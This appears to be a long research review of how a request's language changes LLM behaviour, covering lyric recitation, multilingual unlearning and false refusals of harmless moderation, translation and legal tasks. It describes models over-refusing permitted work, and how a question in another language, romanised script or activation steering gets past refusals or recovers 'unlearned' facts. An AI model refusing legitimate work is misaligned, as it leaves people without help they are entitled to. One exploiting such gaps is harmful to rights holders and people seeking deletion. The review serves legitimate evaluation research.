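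However, Haiku reproduced almost none of the real lyrics for the 36 songs it did not refuse. Average ROUGE-L was 0.10, about the same as when it refused, and no answer shared a run of more than five tokens with the song. The researchers infer that Haiku made the lyrics up. Its refusal failed, but its poor memory for Korean lyrics protected the songwriters. A model that failed to refuse in the same way but remembered the lyrics better would have copied them.

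Recall can also depend on the language of the question. Gemini refused no requests for Chinese songs, yet its average ROUGE-L for them was 0.43 when the question was in Chinese and 0.22 when it was in French. Chen and colleagues describe the effect of question language on copying as minor. It was minor for most models, but Gemini's difference on these songs is a large exception.

Research on books suggests that models can identify a text in other languages much better than they can recall its details. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from 20 English novels, including new machine translations into six languages with no published version of the books. GPT-4o named the book and author for 92.3% of the English passages and 69.4% of the newly translated ones. Its accuracy at filling in a missing character's name was 38.6% in English and 6.3% in the new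 translations. A model may therefore recognise a work well enough to refuse a request for it, even in a language in which it could not supply much of the text.

### Requests to translate protected text

Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded translations, although translating a protected work can also infringe copyright. Their measures of copying would miss translations anyway, because a complete Korean version of a Chinese song would share almost no tokens with the original.

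Xu and colleagues tested translation directly, using text supplied to the models instead of text they had to recall. They gave six models extracts from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, with and without copyright notices, and asked the models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate them. GPT-4 Turbo refused 53.3% of requests to repeat the text but only 19.0% of requests to translate it. The other five models refused between 0% and 4.7% of the translation requests.

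*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a different team, found a similar divide in models that read images. The researchers showed 12 models pictures of protected text, this time including lyrics. With no copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 95.4% of requests to translate the text and 90.7% of requests to repeat it. None of the other 11 models refused more than 13.5% of translation requests. When the researchers added a tool that checks a text's copyright status and warns the model, Gemini 2.0's refusals of translation requests rose from 1.1% to 92.5%. The main results of both studies show how models treat translation as a task, but they don't compare target languages, so they can't show which languages weaken refusal.

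### Newer models and the courts

No published study appears to have repeated the four-by-four lyrics test on models from 2026. *HarmProfile* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok-4.1-fast answered an English request for the full lyrics of a Taylor Swift song with recognisable but incomplete lyrics. This shows that refusal is still not universal, but a single English example can't show whether language affects it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the government institutes' test of ordinary chat in ten languages, found that safeguards against intellectual property violations were the most robust of the five kinds it tested. However, it used two older open models and translated whole requests. It also counted any answer that encouraged violations such as plagiarism as a failure, which is different from reciting a song.

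On 11 November 2025, a Munich court decided a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court held that a model reproduces lyrics in the legal sense both when it memorises them and when it outputs them. On that view, refusing in every language would prevent only the copying that occurs in outputs. The case concerned ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists an appeal as pending. GPT-4o refused all 800 of Chen and colleagues' requests, but none of their songs was German, and the model versions and question wording may also have differed from those in the case.

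Chen and colleagues say that invented lyrics don't infringe copyright, but the Munich court found that some partly invented outputs still infringed because the original lyrics remained recognisable, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports. By that standard, GPT-3.5-Turbo's typical French answer, with a quarter of its lines invented, might well infringe, while its almost wholly invented Korean lyrics probably would not. The court dismissed a separate claim about wrongly attributing altered lyrics to their authors, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

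In July 2026 GEMA also won a case in Munich against the music generator Suno over hits such as "Mambo No. 5", as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported. The court again treated memorisation as copying and applied US law to the training done in the United States, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

American courts have not settled the matter. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers. The argument about users would presumably be stronger when a user switched languages to get past a refusal than when a user asked a plain question in their own language. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing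 in October, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. In November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. As reported, none of these decisions depended on the language of the question.

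## Can knowledge removed in one language be reached through another?

A model that refuses to recite a song may still contain the lyrics, so asking in another language sometimes gets past the refusal. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen facts or texts from a model, such as a private person's details or a protected work, while keeping the rest of its knowledge. If unlearning fully succeeded, the model could not reproduce that material in any language. In experiments, however, models often still give a fact in one language after losing it in another.

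The surest way to remove a text from a model is to train a new one without it, but that costs too much to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods are still mostly a research topic, and as far as Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues know, developers do not yet use them widely in public models (*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026).

### How unlearning works

Most experiments begin by teaching a model facts it cannot already know. TOFU, a standard English test, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the full set, then try to remove what it learned about a few authors. They can also train a reference model on only the remaining authors, which shows how a model behaves if it never learned the removed facts.

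Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Their unlearning method adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

J = F + λR

R is the ordinary training loss on the facts to keep, which falls as the model gives the correct answers more probability. F is the loss on the facts to forget, and λ sets the balance between the two. For F, they used direct preference optimisation, which pairs the true answer *y*⁻ to each question *x* with a reply *y*⁺ such as "I don't know":

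F = −log σ( β [ log( p(*y*⁺|*x*) ÷ p₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( p(*y*⁻|*x*) ÷ p₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

p is the probability that the model now gives a reply, p₀ is the probability before unlearning, β controls the strength of the push, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Before training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and F is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of "I don't know" and halves the probability of the true answer, F falls to 0.22. Other methods use a different F. The simplest, gradient ascent, only makes the true answer less likely.

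F depends on particular words in a particular language. If researchers train a model to unlearn a fact in English, they calculate F using only English questions and answers, so F doesn't require the model to lose the same fact in Turkish. This version of F also rewards something close to a refusal, so a model could satisfy it by learning to say "I don't know" while keeping the fact.

### Routes from question to answer

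The widest test so far covers 174 combinations of language and script, counting Chinese in simplified and traditional characters as two. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, about TOFU's authors. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of 27 languages, then used three methods to unlearn some of the authors in the same language, producing 243 unlearned models.

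They call each pairing of a question language with an answer language a route. For a model trained in Spanish, Spanish→Spanish is the trained route. Hindi→Spanish changes only the question's language, and Hindi→Hindi changes both. To compare routes, they measured how much probability the model gave the correct answer and calculated the share of access left after unlearning:

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) ÷ (p_taught − p_reference)

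This R is unrelated to the R in the loss function. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 after learning it and 0.24 after unlearning it, while the reference model gives it 0.10. Then R is (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%, so unlearning has removed 80% of the access.

Skow and colleagues stopped each unlearning run once it had removed about 95% of the access on the trained route. Without this rule, a fact might remain accessible in Hindi only because the unlearning had been weak everywhere. The table gives the average share of access removed on each kind of route and two measures of how evenly the removal spread when both languages changed.

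| Method | Trained route | Question language changed | Both languages changed | Access left in the worst language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% | 18.0% |

SimNPO makes the unwanted answers less likely, GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the facts to keep, and RMU disrupts the model's activations on the facts to forget. A figure above 100% means the answer became less likely than in the reference model.

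Fewer than 20% of the other languages lost as much access to the removed knowledge as the trained language did. This is a strict standard, since the trained languages lost nearly all access. With a threshold of 90%, 18% to 71% of the other languages passed, depending on the method.

Changing only the question's language preserved little access, probably because the answer still used the words that unlearning had made unlikely. An answer in Hindi uses different words, which training in Spanish never directly penalised. Learning followed a similar pattern. Teaching the facts raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on the trained route, by 0.47 when only the question's language changed, and by 0.09 when the answer's language changed too. The last figure is low partly because these models are weak in some of the 174 languages, so Skow and colleagues left out routes on which the model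 had gained little access.

Removal worked much less well in some languages than on average. When both languages changed, RMU left 36.5% of access on average but 75.4% in the worst language. GradDiff overshot on average and still left about a quarter of the access in its worst language. The worst language sometimes had plenty of training text. It was Russian for 27 of the 70 RMU models in this comparison and English for another 10. With SimNPO, no language was the worst for more than five models, so a developer could not rely on checking a few languages known to be weak.

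Script matters as well as language. Skow and colleagues applied unlearning to a fact in a model, using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, with answers always in Hindi script. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script. Romanising a request also weakened refusal in Nawal and colleagues' agent tests, though that was a change in compliance, not knowledge.

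### Is it enough to unlearn in every language?

Skow and colleagues tested this on models that had learned the facts in six languages. They used SimNPO to remove the facts in English only, in the best set of three languages, or in all six. A language model then graded the models' written answers in all six languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that gave the whole fact | Garbled answers | Probability lost on facts to keep |
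|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Using all six languages still left about one answer in seven fully correct. Skow and colleagues argue that using all six also damages the model more. It did more damage than using the best three languages, but the loss on the facts the model was meant to keep was almost the same as with English alone. The garbled answers were replies about the facts it was meant to forget, so they are weak evidence of harm to its other abilities.

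A developer also can't know in advance which three languages are best for removing knowledge. The team's method for choosing them, COVER, compares how the model represents harmless text in each language. On new sets of invented authors, its choices left 7.8% to 27.3% less access through the other three languages than the average choice of three did.

### The language in which the model learned the fact

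Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about the authors in one language, made it unlearn two of them in the same language or another, and then asked about them again. Another model scored whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table gives scores out of 100 for questions in the language the model was taught in, calculated from the published changes.

| Learned in | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in one of the others |
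|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | – | 76 to 86 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 | 84 to 88 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 | 80 to 87 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 | 84 to 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 | 70 to 83 |

Facts learned in Chinese survived unlearning in every other language. Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts learned in German or Turkish, but unlearning in German or Turkish lowered scores on facts learned in English by only 16 or 17 points.

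The researchers attribute the differences to shared scripts, shared language families and the amount of pretraining text in each language. Script looks more important than family in these results. After unlearning in English, scores fell 55 points in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but shares its script, and 10 points in Russian, which is related to English but uses a different script. With only five languages, though, other differences between Turkish and Russian could be responsible.

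A company that receives a deletion request usually would not know which language its model learned the fact from. If the model learned it from Chinese web pages, the table suggests that unlearning it in English might have no effect on the model's answers in Chinese.

### Knowing the answer and being able to say it

The model that learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked about them in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by more than half. Xiang and colleagues suspected that the model could access the facts when asked in English but could not express the answers in that language.

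They tested this by asking a question in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the fact. Scores rose for all 20 language pairs, by an average of 20 points. The gains ranged from 5 points to 61, with the largest for German questions about facts learned in English. Much of the apparent ignorance was therefore difficulty in producing the answer. The test appears to have used the models before unlearning, so it shows that a model can answer a question in one language using facts learned in another, but not that changing the answer language recovers facts that have been removed.

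If two languages share access to a fact, unlearning it in one should affect the other. Language pairs with larger gains tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning, but the correlation of 0.50 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs.

The models' internal activations also suggest that knowledge is shared across languages, while expression is more specific to each one. When Xiang and colleagues compared the same question in two languages, the activations were similar through the early and middle layers and diverged in the later ones, where the model produces its output. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left most of this pattern intact. The division between earlier and later layers isn't clean, however, because a second analysis distinguished the unlearned model from the taught one as early as layer 10 for Chinese questions.

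Changing the activations while the model ran restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. This intervention requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tuned it on the forgotten facts themselves, so these are worst-case figures. Even so, it could not have restored facts that unlearning had erased, so in these cases unlearning was much closer to refusal than its name suggests.

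This result fits the distinction Lizzo and Heck (2026) draw in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* between behavioural forgetting and inaccessibility. A model has behaviourally forgotten a fact if it fails to give it on a particular test. The fact is inaccessible only if nobody can recover it by any of a stated range of means, which is presumably what a person asking for deletion wants. Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a test in one language is evidence only of behavioural forgetting.

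### Forgetting a fact everywhere or in one language only

Some researchers intend for a fact removed in one language to survive in others. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) set two goals. In common-goal forgetting, the model should lose a fact in every language. In language-conditioned forgetting, it should lose the fact in one chosen language and keep it in the others. They present the second goal as a test of control and do not claim that it deletes anything.

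Their facts concern real events that happened after Llama-3.1-8B, the model they used, was released. They taught it the facts in ten languages, then applied unlearning in one language at a time. Each fact to forget has a similar fact to keep. For example, the model might have to forget details of Hurricane Helene but remember the same kinds of details about Hurricane Milton.

The next table shows the common-goal results for four of the six methods. The scores are average ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap used in the lyrics study, where 1 is a perfect match.

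| Model | Facts to forget: unlearning language | Facts to forget: other languages | Facts to keep: unlearning language | Facts to keep: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the facts to forget | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
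| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

In Shao and colleagues' study, all six unlearning methods suppressed the facts too much, on average, in the languages not used for unlearning. Each method's average score in those languages was below 0.21, the score of a model that had never learned the facts. Shao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forgetting was incomplete, because scores were higher in those languages than in the unlearning language.

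The clearest evidence of incomplete forgetting comes from specific language pairs. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 on English questions, while unlearning in English left 0.009 on Bengali ones. With gradient ascent, unlearning in English or Japanese reduced scores to nearly zero in every language, but unlearning in Arabic left an average of 0.221 in the others. A successful test in one direction is therefore weak evidence that unlearning will work in the reverse direction.

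Language-conditioned forgetting, in which a model should forget facts in one language but keep them in others, failed with every method. In the languages where the model was supposed to keep the facts, scores fell from 0.81 before unlearning to between 0.10 and 0.18 afterwards. Much of this drop was general damage. With NPO, scores in those languages fell by 0.71 for the facts targeted for forgetting, but also by 0.47 for similar facts the model was meant to keep. The training to keep these similar facts used only the unlearning language, which may be why they scored so badly in the others. At the extreme, NPO in Arabic left them at 0.596 in Arabic and 0.030 on average in the other languages.

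Confining forgetting to one language may still be possible. An earlier study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), looked for patterns in a model's weights that encoded the same facts in different languages. Removing the part that the languages shared made the model forget the facts in all of them, while removing the part specific to one language made it forget mainly in that language. This is direct evidence for a shared store of knowledge with smaller language-specific parts.

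That study used its own unlearning method, UNLEARN. Unlearning counts as successful if a statistical test cannot distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts, which is weaker than showing the two are the same. The ordinary version of UNLEARN also worked unevenly across languages. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in Hindi script.

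Shao and colleagues also told their models to answer in a different language from the question. Unlike Xiang's team, they found that this reduced access to the removed facts. Under the common goal, the average score on facts the models were meant to forget fell from 0.066 to 0.024, probably because the models had learned every fact in all ten languages, so switching made the task harder without giving them a better-learned answer. Scores on facts they were meant to keep fell too, which also suggests that the switch itself was the problem.

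### What counts as forgotten?

Unlearning can itself change the language of an answer. In one case in *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly answered an English question with "wolves", but after unlearning its preferred word was "lobos", Spanish for wolves. ROUGE-L, a word-matching score, would treat the key word as missing, although anyone who reads Spanish would have the answer. Shao and colleagues' main results rely on word matching and a measure of similar meaning, so some of the forgetting they report could be a change of language. They do not say how often their models switched languages.

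Probabilities can also overstate how well unlearning has worked. Hwang and colleagues taught Gemma3-12B facts about invented people in four languages, then used LingTea, an unlearning method designed for multilingual models, to remove 1% of the people. The average probability of the expected answer fell from 100% to 45%, yet 92% of the model's answers were still correct. In four languages not used in the training, the probability fell from 56% to 26%, but the share of correct answers fell only from 77% to 73%. Skow and colleagues' results for 174 languages are based on probabilities, so they may make unlearning look more effective than the model's answers would.

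The number of facts also matters. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tested NPO and scored how far knowledge persists across languages after unlearning. The scores were 0.05 to 0.18 for the smallest set of facts and up to 0.44 for larger ones. Xiang and colleagues removed only two authors at a time, so their results may not hold for removing a whole collection of books.

It is less clear whether these findings apply to what models learn in their original training. Shao and colleagues taught the model even the real events in their test through brief extra training, with one core question and answer per fact in each language. A famous song probably appears in the original training data many times, in several languages and alongside commentary. Xiang and colleagues cite early evidence that unlearning affects knowledge from the two kinds of training differently.

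Most of the models were also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning usually spread better between languages in Llama 4 than in Llama 3, so the gaps may be narrower in stronger models. But natural text may be harder to remove. When Skow and colleagues used news articles with human translations in eight languages, COVER's choice of languages reduced the remaining access by only 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen, even when the prompts came from the start of an article.

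## Does the language of offensive text decide whether harmless tasks are refused?

A moderator might give a model an abusive post and ask it to translate, classify or politely rewrite it. These requests are acceptable because only the supplied text is offensive. Models still refuse some of them, and the refusal rate varies widely between languages. The main study used different posts in each language, which makes it hard to show that language causes the variation.

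### Toxic text and unacceptable tasks

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, use two functions to label the text and the task separately. Each request *x* contains an instruction and a text. t(*x*) is 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if not, while g(*x*) is 1 if the task itself is inadmissible, such as inciting harm, and 0 if it is acceptable. The table gives invented examples.

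| | Acceptable task, g(*x*) = 0 | Inadmissible task, g(*x*) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, t(*x*) = 0 | Translate a recipe | Turn a biography into an attack on the person's religion |
| Toxic text, t(*x*) = 1 | Rewrite an insult politely | Make an insult more hateful |

If M(*x*) is the model's answer and r is 1 for a refusal, the set of false refusals is

F = { *x* : g(*x*) = 0 and r(M(*x*)) = 1 }.

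Since t(*x*) does not appear in this definition, toxic text alone never justifies a refusal. A model that refused exactly when the text was toxic would handle only one of the two requests in the bottom row correctly, because it would refuse to rewrite the insult politely. It would also wrongly agree to write the attack on the person's religion.

Im and colleagues also count partial refusals, in which the model does the task but adds moral advice, so their refusal rates are higher than if they counted only outright refusals.

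### Rewriting abuse in six languages

Detoxification means rewriting a hostile text to remove the abuse but keep the meaning. Im and colleagues tested nine models on three English datasets totalling about 47,000 posts. They then tested five models on posts in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. They instructed the models to "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." Microsoft's Phi-4 labelled the refusals and agreed with the human consensus on 87% of 200 answers.

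False refusal was lowest in Chinese, at 0.44% for GPT-4o-mini, and highest in Spanish, at over 40% for Gemma 2 9B. Comparing two different models exaggerates the gap between the languages, but Spanish had the highest rates across the models.

The posts are a bigger problem for the comparison because their sources differ by language. The French, German and Spanish posts come from one research project, the Korean ones from another, and the Chinese ones from a source that Im and colleagues cite as a paper on moderating games. These differences could matter a lot, since even within English, Mixtral refused 3.7% of the posts in one dataset and 32.5% in another. Im and colleagues suggest that the second dataset produced more refusals because it names social groups more often.

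They measured the effect of the group mentioned in a post with a ratio:

R = (group's share of false refusals) ÷ (group's share of all posts).

In English, R averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. An R of 1.63 means that if 10% of the posts concerned nationality, about 16% of the refusals would concern it. A Spanish dataset with many posts about nationality could therefore produce more refusals than a Chinese one with few, even if the model treated the two languages identically. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of language here.

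Refusals are common enough to get in the way of building datasets. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used nine open models to detoxify texts in German, French, Spanish and Russian, and had to train a separate classifier to remove the refusals. They report how many rewrites they kept from each model, but these counts don't measure how often each one refused.

### The same posts in Chinese

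A second experiment by Im and colleagues comes closer to isolating language, because it uses the same posts in both conditions. They used Qwen-MT to translate the posts from one English dataset into Chinese. GPT-4o-mini detoxified the Chinese versions, and the results were translated back into English. The false refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%, or from roughly 1,400 to 130 of about 12,000 posts.

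Chinese could have this effect because GPT-4o-mini is less likely to refuse in Chinese, or because the translation made the posts milder. Two of the study's measurements are relevant to this question, but neither is conclusive.

The first is the toxicity of the refused posts, scored from 0 to 1 on the original English. It averaged 0.7220 for the posts refused in English and 0.6053 for those still refused after translation. If the second group is a subset of the first, the posts refused only in English averaged about 0.73, so translation mostly prevented refusals of the more toxic posts. This pattern would appear if the translator toned down the worst abuse or if the model was less sensitive to abuse in Chinese. Scoring the Chinese versions for toxicity could have helped distinguish these explanations.

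Swear words appeared in 17.71% of refused posts before translation and 16.60% after. If Qwen-MT had mainly removed swearing, that share should have fallen more. But the second figure represents only about 22 of 130 posts, and a post can be abusive without swear words.

The second measurement is similarity. Qwen-MT's translations scored 22.55 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference version, and 0.86 on BERTScore, which compares meaning. Raw BERTScores can be high even for unrelated sentences, and a translation could score well on either measure while replacing a slur with a neutral word. The final English rewrites had a BERTScore of 0.3524 against the original posts, on a scale adjusted so that unrelated sentences score about zero. This score is hard to interpret without the same figure for posts detoxified directly in English, because even a good rewrite should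 differ from the original.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much softening to expect. The study used GPT-5-mini to translate safety tests into 11 languages, and another model labelled each prompt as harmful or benign without seeing the other versions. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 5.4% benign in Chinese, and some of those changes were the labelling model's errors. Translation into Chinese removed about 91% of GPT-4o-mini's refusals, so softening on that scale would explain only a small part of the drop. The comparison is loose because the translator was different and slang-filled abuse is probably harder to translate than the prompts in safety tests.

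A better control would translate the posts into Chinese and back into English before asking for a rewrite. Nawal and colleagues used this kind of control with agents and found that altered wording could explain the whole increase in page fetches for Chinese requests. Without that control, I would attribute some of the drop in Im and colleagues' study to softer wording, but probably not most of it.

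Even if wording had no effect, the experiment could not separate the effect of the post's language from that of the response's language, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote its rewrites of the Chinese posts in Chinese.

### Is a low rate a good sign?

A model has two ways to avoid false refusals. It can notice the offence and recognise that the task is acceptable, or it can fail to notice the offence at all. A simple model of the refusal rate is

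P(refuse) = P(notice) × P(refuse | notice).

Suppose a model notices the offence in 90% of offensive English posts and wrongly refuses harmless tasks on 13% of those, for an overall rate of 11.7%. In Chinese, the rate could fall to about 1% either because the model still notices the offence in 90% of posts but refuses only 1.2% of those, or because it notices the offence in only 8% of posts and still refuses 13% of those. In the second case, the model might also help people write abuse in Chinese.

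Im and colleagues say the low Chinese rates "likely reflect under-sensitivity" to offence. They cite earlier work in which models often failed to identify unsafe Chinese content.

Their experiment can't confirm this. A rewrite that removed the abuse would show that the model had noticed it, but they report no toxicity scores for the rewrites.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested Llama 3.1 8B by asking it directly whether posts in 17 languages were toxic. In six of the seven lower-resource languages, Llama judged the posts more accurately after translating them into English. It therefore seems to miss some offence in those languages, but the study did not test Chinese.

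Another way is to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Al Sahili and colleagues gave two models the same 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, in English and 11 other languages. The table shows the percentage refused in four of these languages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless |
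|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 93.7 | 18.9 | 83.1 | 18.1 |
| Chinese | 91.2 | 15.1 | 80.8 | 13.0 |
| Hindi | 86.4 | 14.3 | 83.9 | 19.8 |
| Turkish | 69.5 | 10.7 | 75.1 | 20.6 |

Llama had its lowest false refusal rate in Turkish, but it also refused far fewer unsafe requests there than in English (69.5% against 97.5%), so the low rate does not mean that it performed best in Turkish. Qwen was worse outside English at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones. Its false refusals rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, while its refusals of unsafe requests mostly stayed near the English rate of 81.5%.

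These prompts were whole translated requests with no supplied text, so they don't test detoxification. They do show that weaker safety training in a language can either raise or lower the rate of false refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) argues that models become more cautious in languages where they have had little safety training, and reports that Llama 2 models generally refused more harmless prompts in Chinese and Japanese than in French and Italian. In detoxification, by contrast, refusal rates for Chinese were low.

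### When the translator refuses

Translation is a useful test because the target language can change while the source text stays the same. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) compared translation systems on 997 sentences in every direction between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of the roughly 20,000 translations (0.55%), and PaLM 2 returned nothing for 23 (0.12%). The researchers checked every blank by hand, and all involved subjects such as drugs, explosives, sexual content or racial stereotypes.

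One English sentence, about an apartment exploding when an official arrived, was translated into Polish, but its Czech translation was blocked. The English text was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the target language or from chance. This is only one example, and the 109 blank outputs across 20 translation directions average about five per direction, too few to rank the languages. A separate filter that checks the finished translation could also have blocked the Czech version, in which case the model did not refuse.

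Blocked translations matter more when another system depends on them. In the Meta study, Llama translated posts into English so that an English classifier could check them for toxicity. When Llama refused, the classifier had no translation to check. Suppose 100 posts are toxic, the translator refuses 20 of them, and the classifier catches 90% of the rest. It finds 72 toxic posts instead of 90. If the pipeline passed on the refusal message as the translation, the classifier would probably mark those 20 posts as harmless.

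The study defines the refusal rate of a translator T over *N* posts as

R(T) = (1/*N*) Σ [ P(T(*xᵢ*) is a refusal) > 0.95 ],

where a refusal detector supplies the probability and each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds. Further training on translation examples lowered this rate in all 17 languages. In a sample of posts that the original Llama had apparently refused, the retrained version translated every one.

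Refusal rates are less reliable in some languages because the detector sometimes flags answers that aren't refusals. When people checked flagged answers, all of those in Thai and German were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. A difference between the German and Levantine Arabic rates would therefore partly reflect the detector's mistakes.

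Refusing to translate can also weaken later safety training. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a team that needed harmful requests in other languages to teach a model to refuse them. Because chat models often declined to translate such requests, the team used Google's conventional translation service for the data that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, about 5% of the total. Newer chat models may refuse less often. In Al Sahili and colleagues' trial translations into Thai, GPT-4o produced some apparent refusals, while GPT-5-mini produced none with the same instructions.

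### Tests from 2026

The closest recent parallel to detoxification is a study that uses court records. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, in matching English, French and German versions. They ran the test with and without an opening line in which the user claims to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, first without that line and then with it.

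| Model | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 69.0 | 25.6 → 28.5 | 12.5 → 23.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4 → 3.9 | 0.8 → 2.5 | 1.1 → 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 |

Llama refused most often in German without the opening line, but most often in English, by a wide margin, with it. A ranking of languages from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even when the supplied text is the same. The line sharply increased Apertus's refusals only in French. The same happened on a separate set of harmless questions, where its average refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 25.0% in French and from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. Gemma and Qwen almost never refused the court paragraphs in any language, so the problem is avoidable even in small models.

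Larger open models also differ greatly. Neuwinger and colleagues found average false refusal rates, across as many as 60 languages, of 3.2% for Gemma 4 31B, 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 31.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen's rate was 17.0% on a second set of prompts, so the choice of prompts matters here too. Safety improvements can also bring more false refusals. Between two versions of Apertus 8B, unsafe compliance with translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while false refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%.

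In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate 500 prompts, 125 of them harmless, into 12 South Asian languages. They report that some of the ten models refused harmless prompts too often in low-resource scripts. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in all 12 languages, but the labels may be more consistent than this figure suggests. If each language independently had an 84% chance of receiving a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

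None of these 2026 tests repeats the detoxification experiment on a leading closed model. The nearest evidence comes from tests of agents, in which closed models fetched a page for about 95% of harmless requests in every language tested, but those requests did not involve rewriting or translating abuse. A clean test would give a current model the same posts in several languages while keeping the language of the instruction and the answer the same. Native speakers would check that each version was equally offensive, which is difficult for words that are offensive in only one language. The test would also include requests to make the posts more abusive, to show whether a model that rarely refuses harmless requests detects the abuse.

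## Where inside a model does language weaken refusal?

When a model helps with a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, the answer doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or detected it and helped anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open models because they can read and change the numbers inside them. Their studies offer three explanations. The simplest, poor separation, is that harmful and harmless requests look too alike inside the model when they are not in English. The weak-signal explanation is that the model separates them, but the signal of harm is too weak to trigger a refusal. The late-refusal explanation is that detection works much the same in every language, but the later parts of the model that produce the refusal differ between languages.

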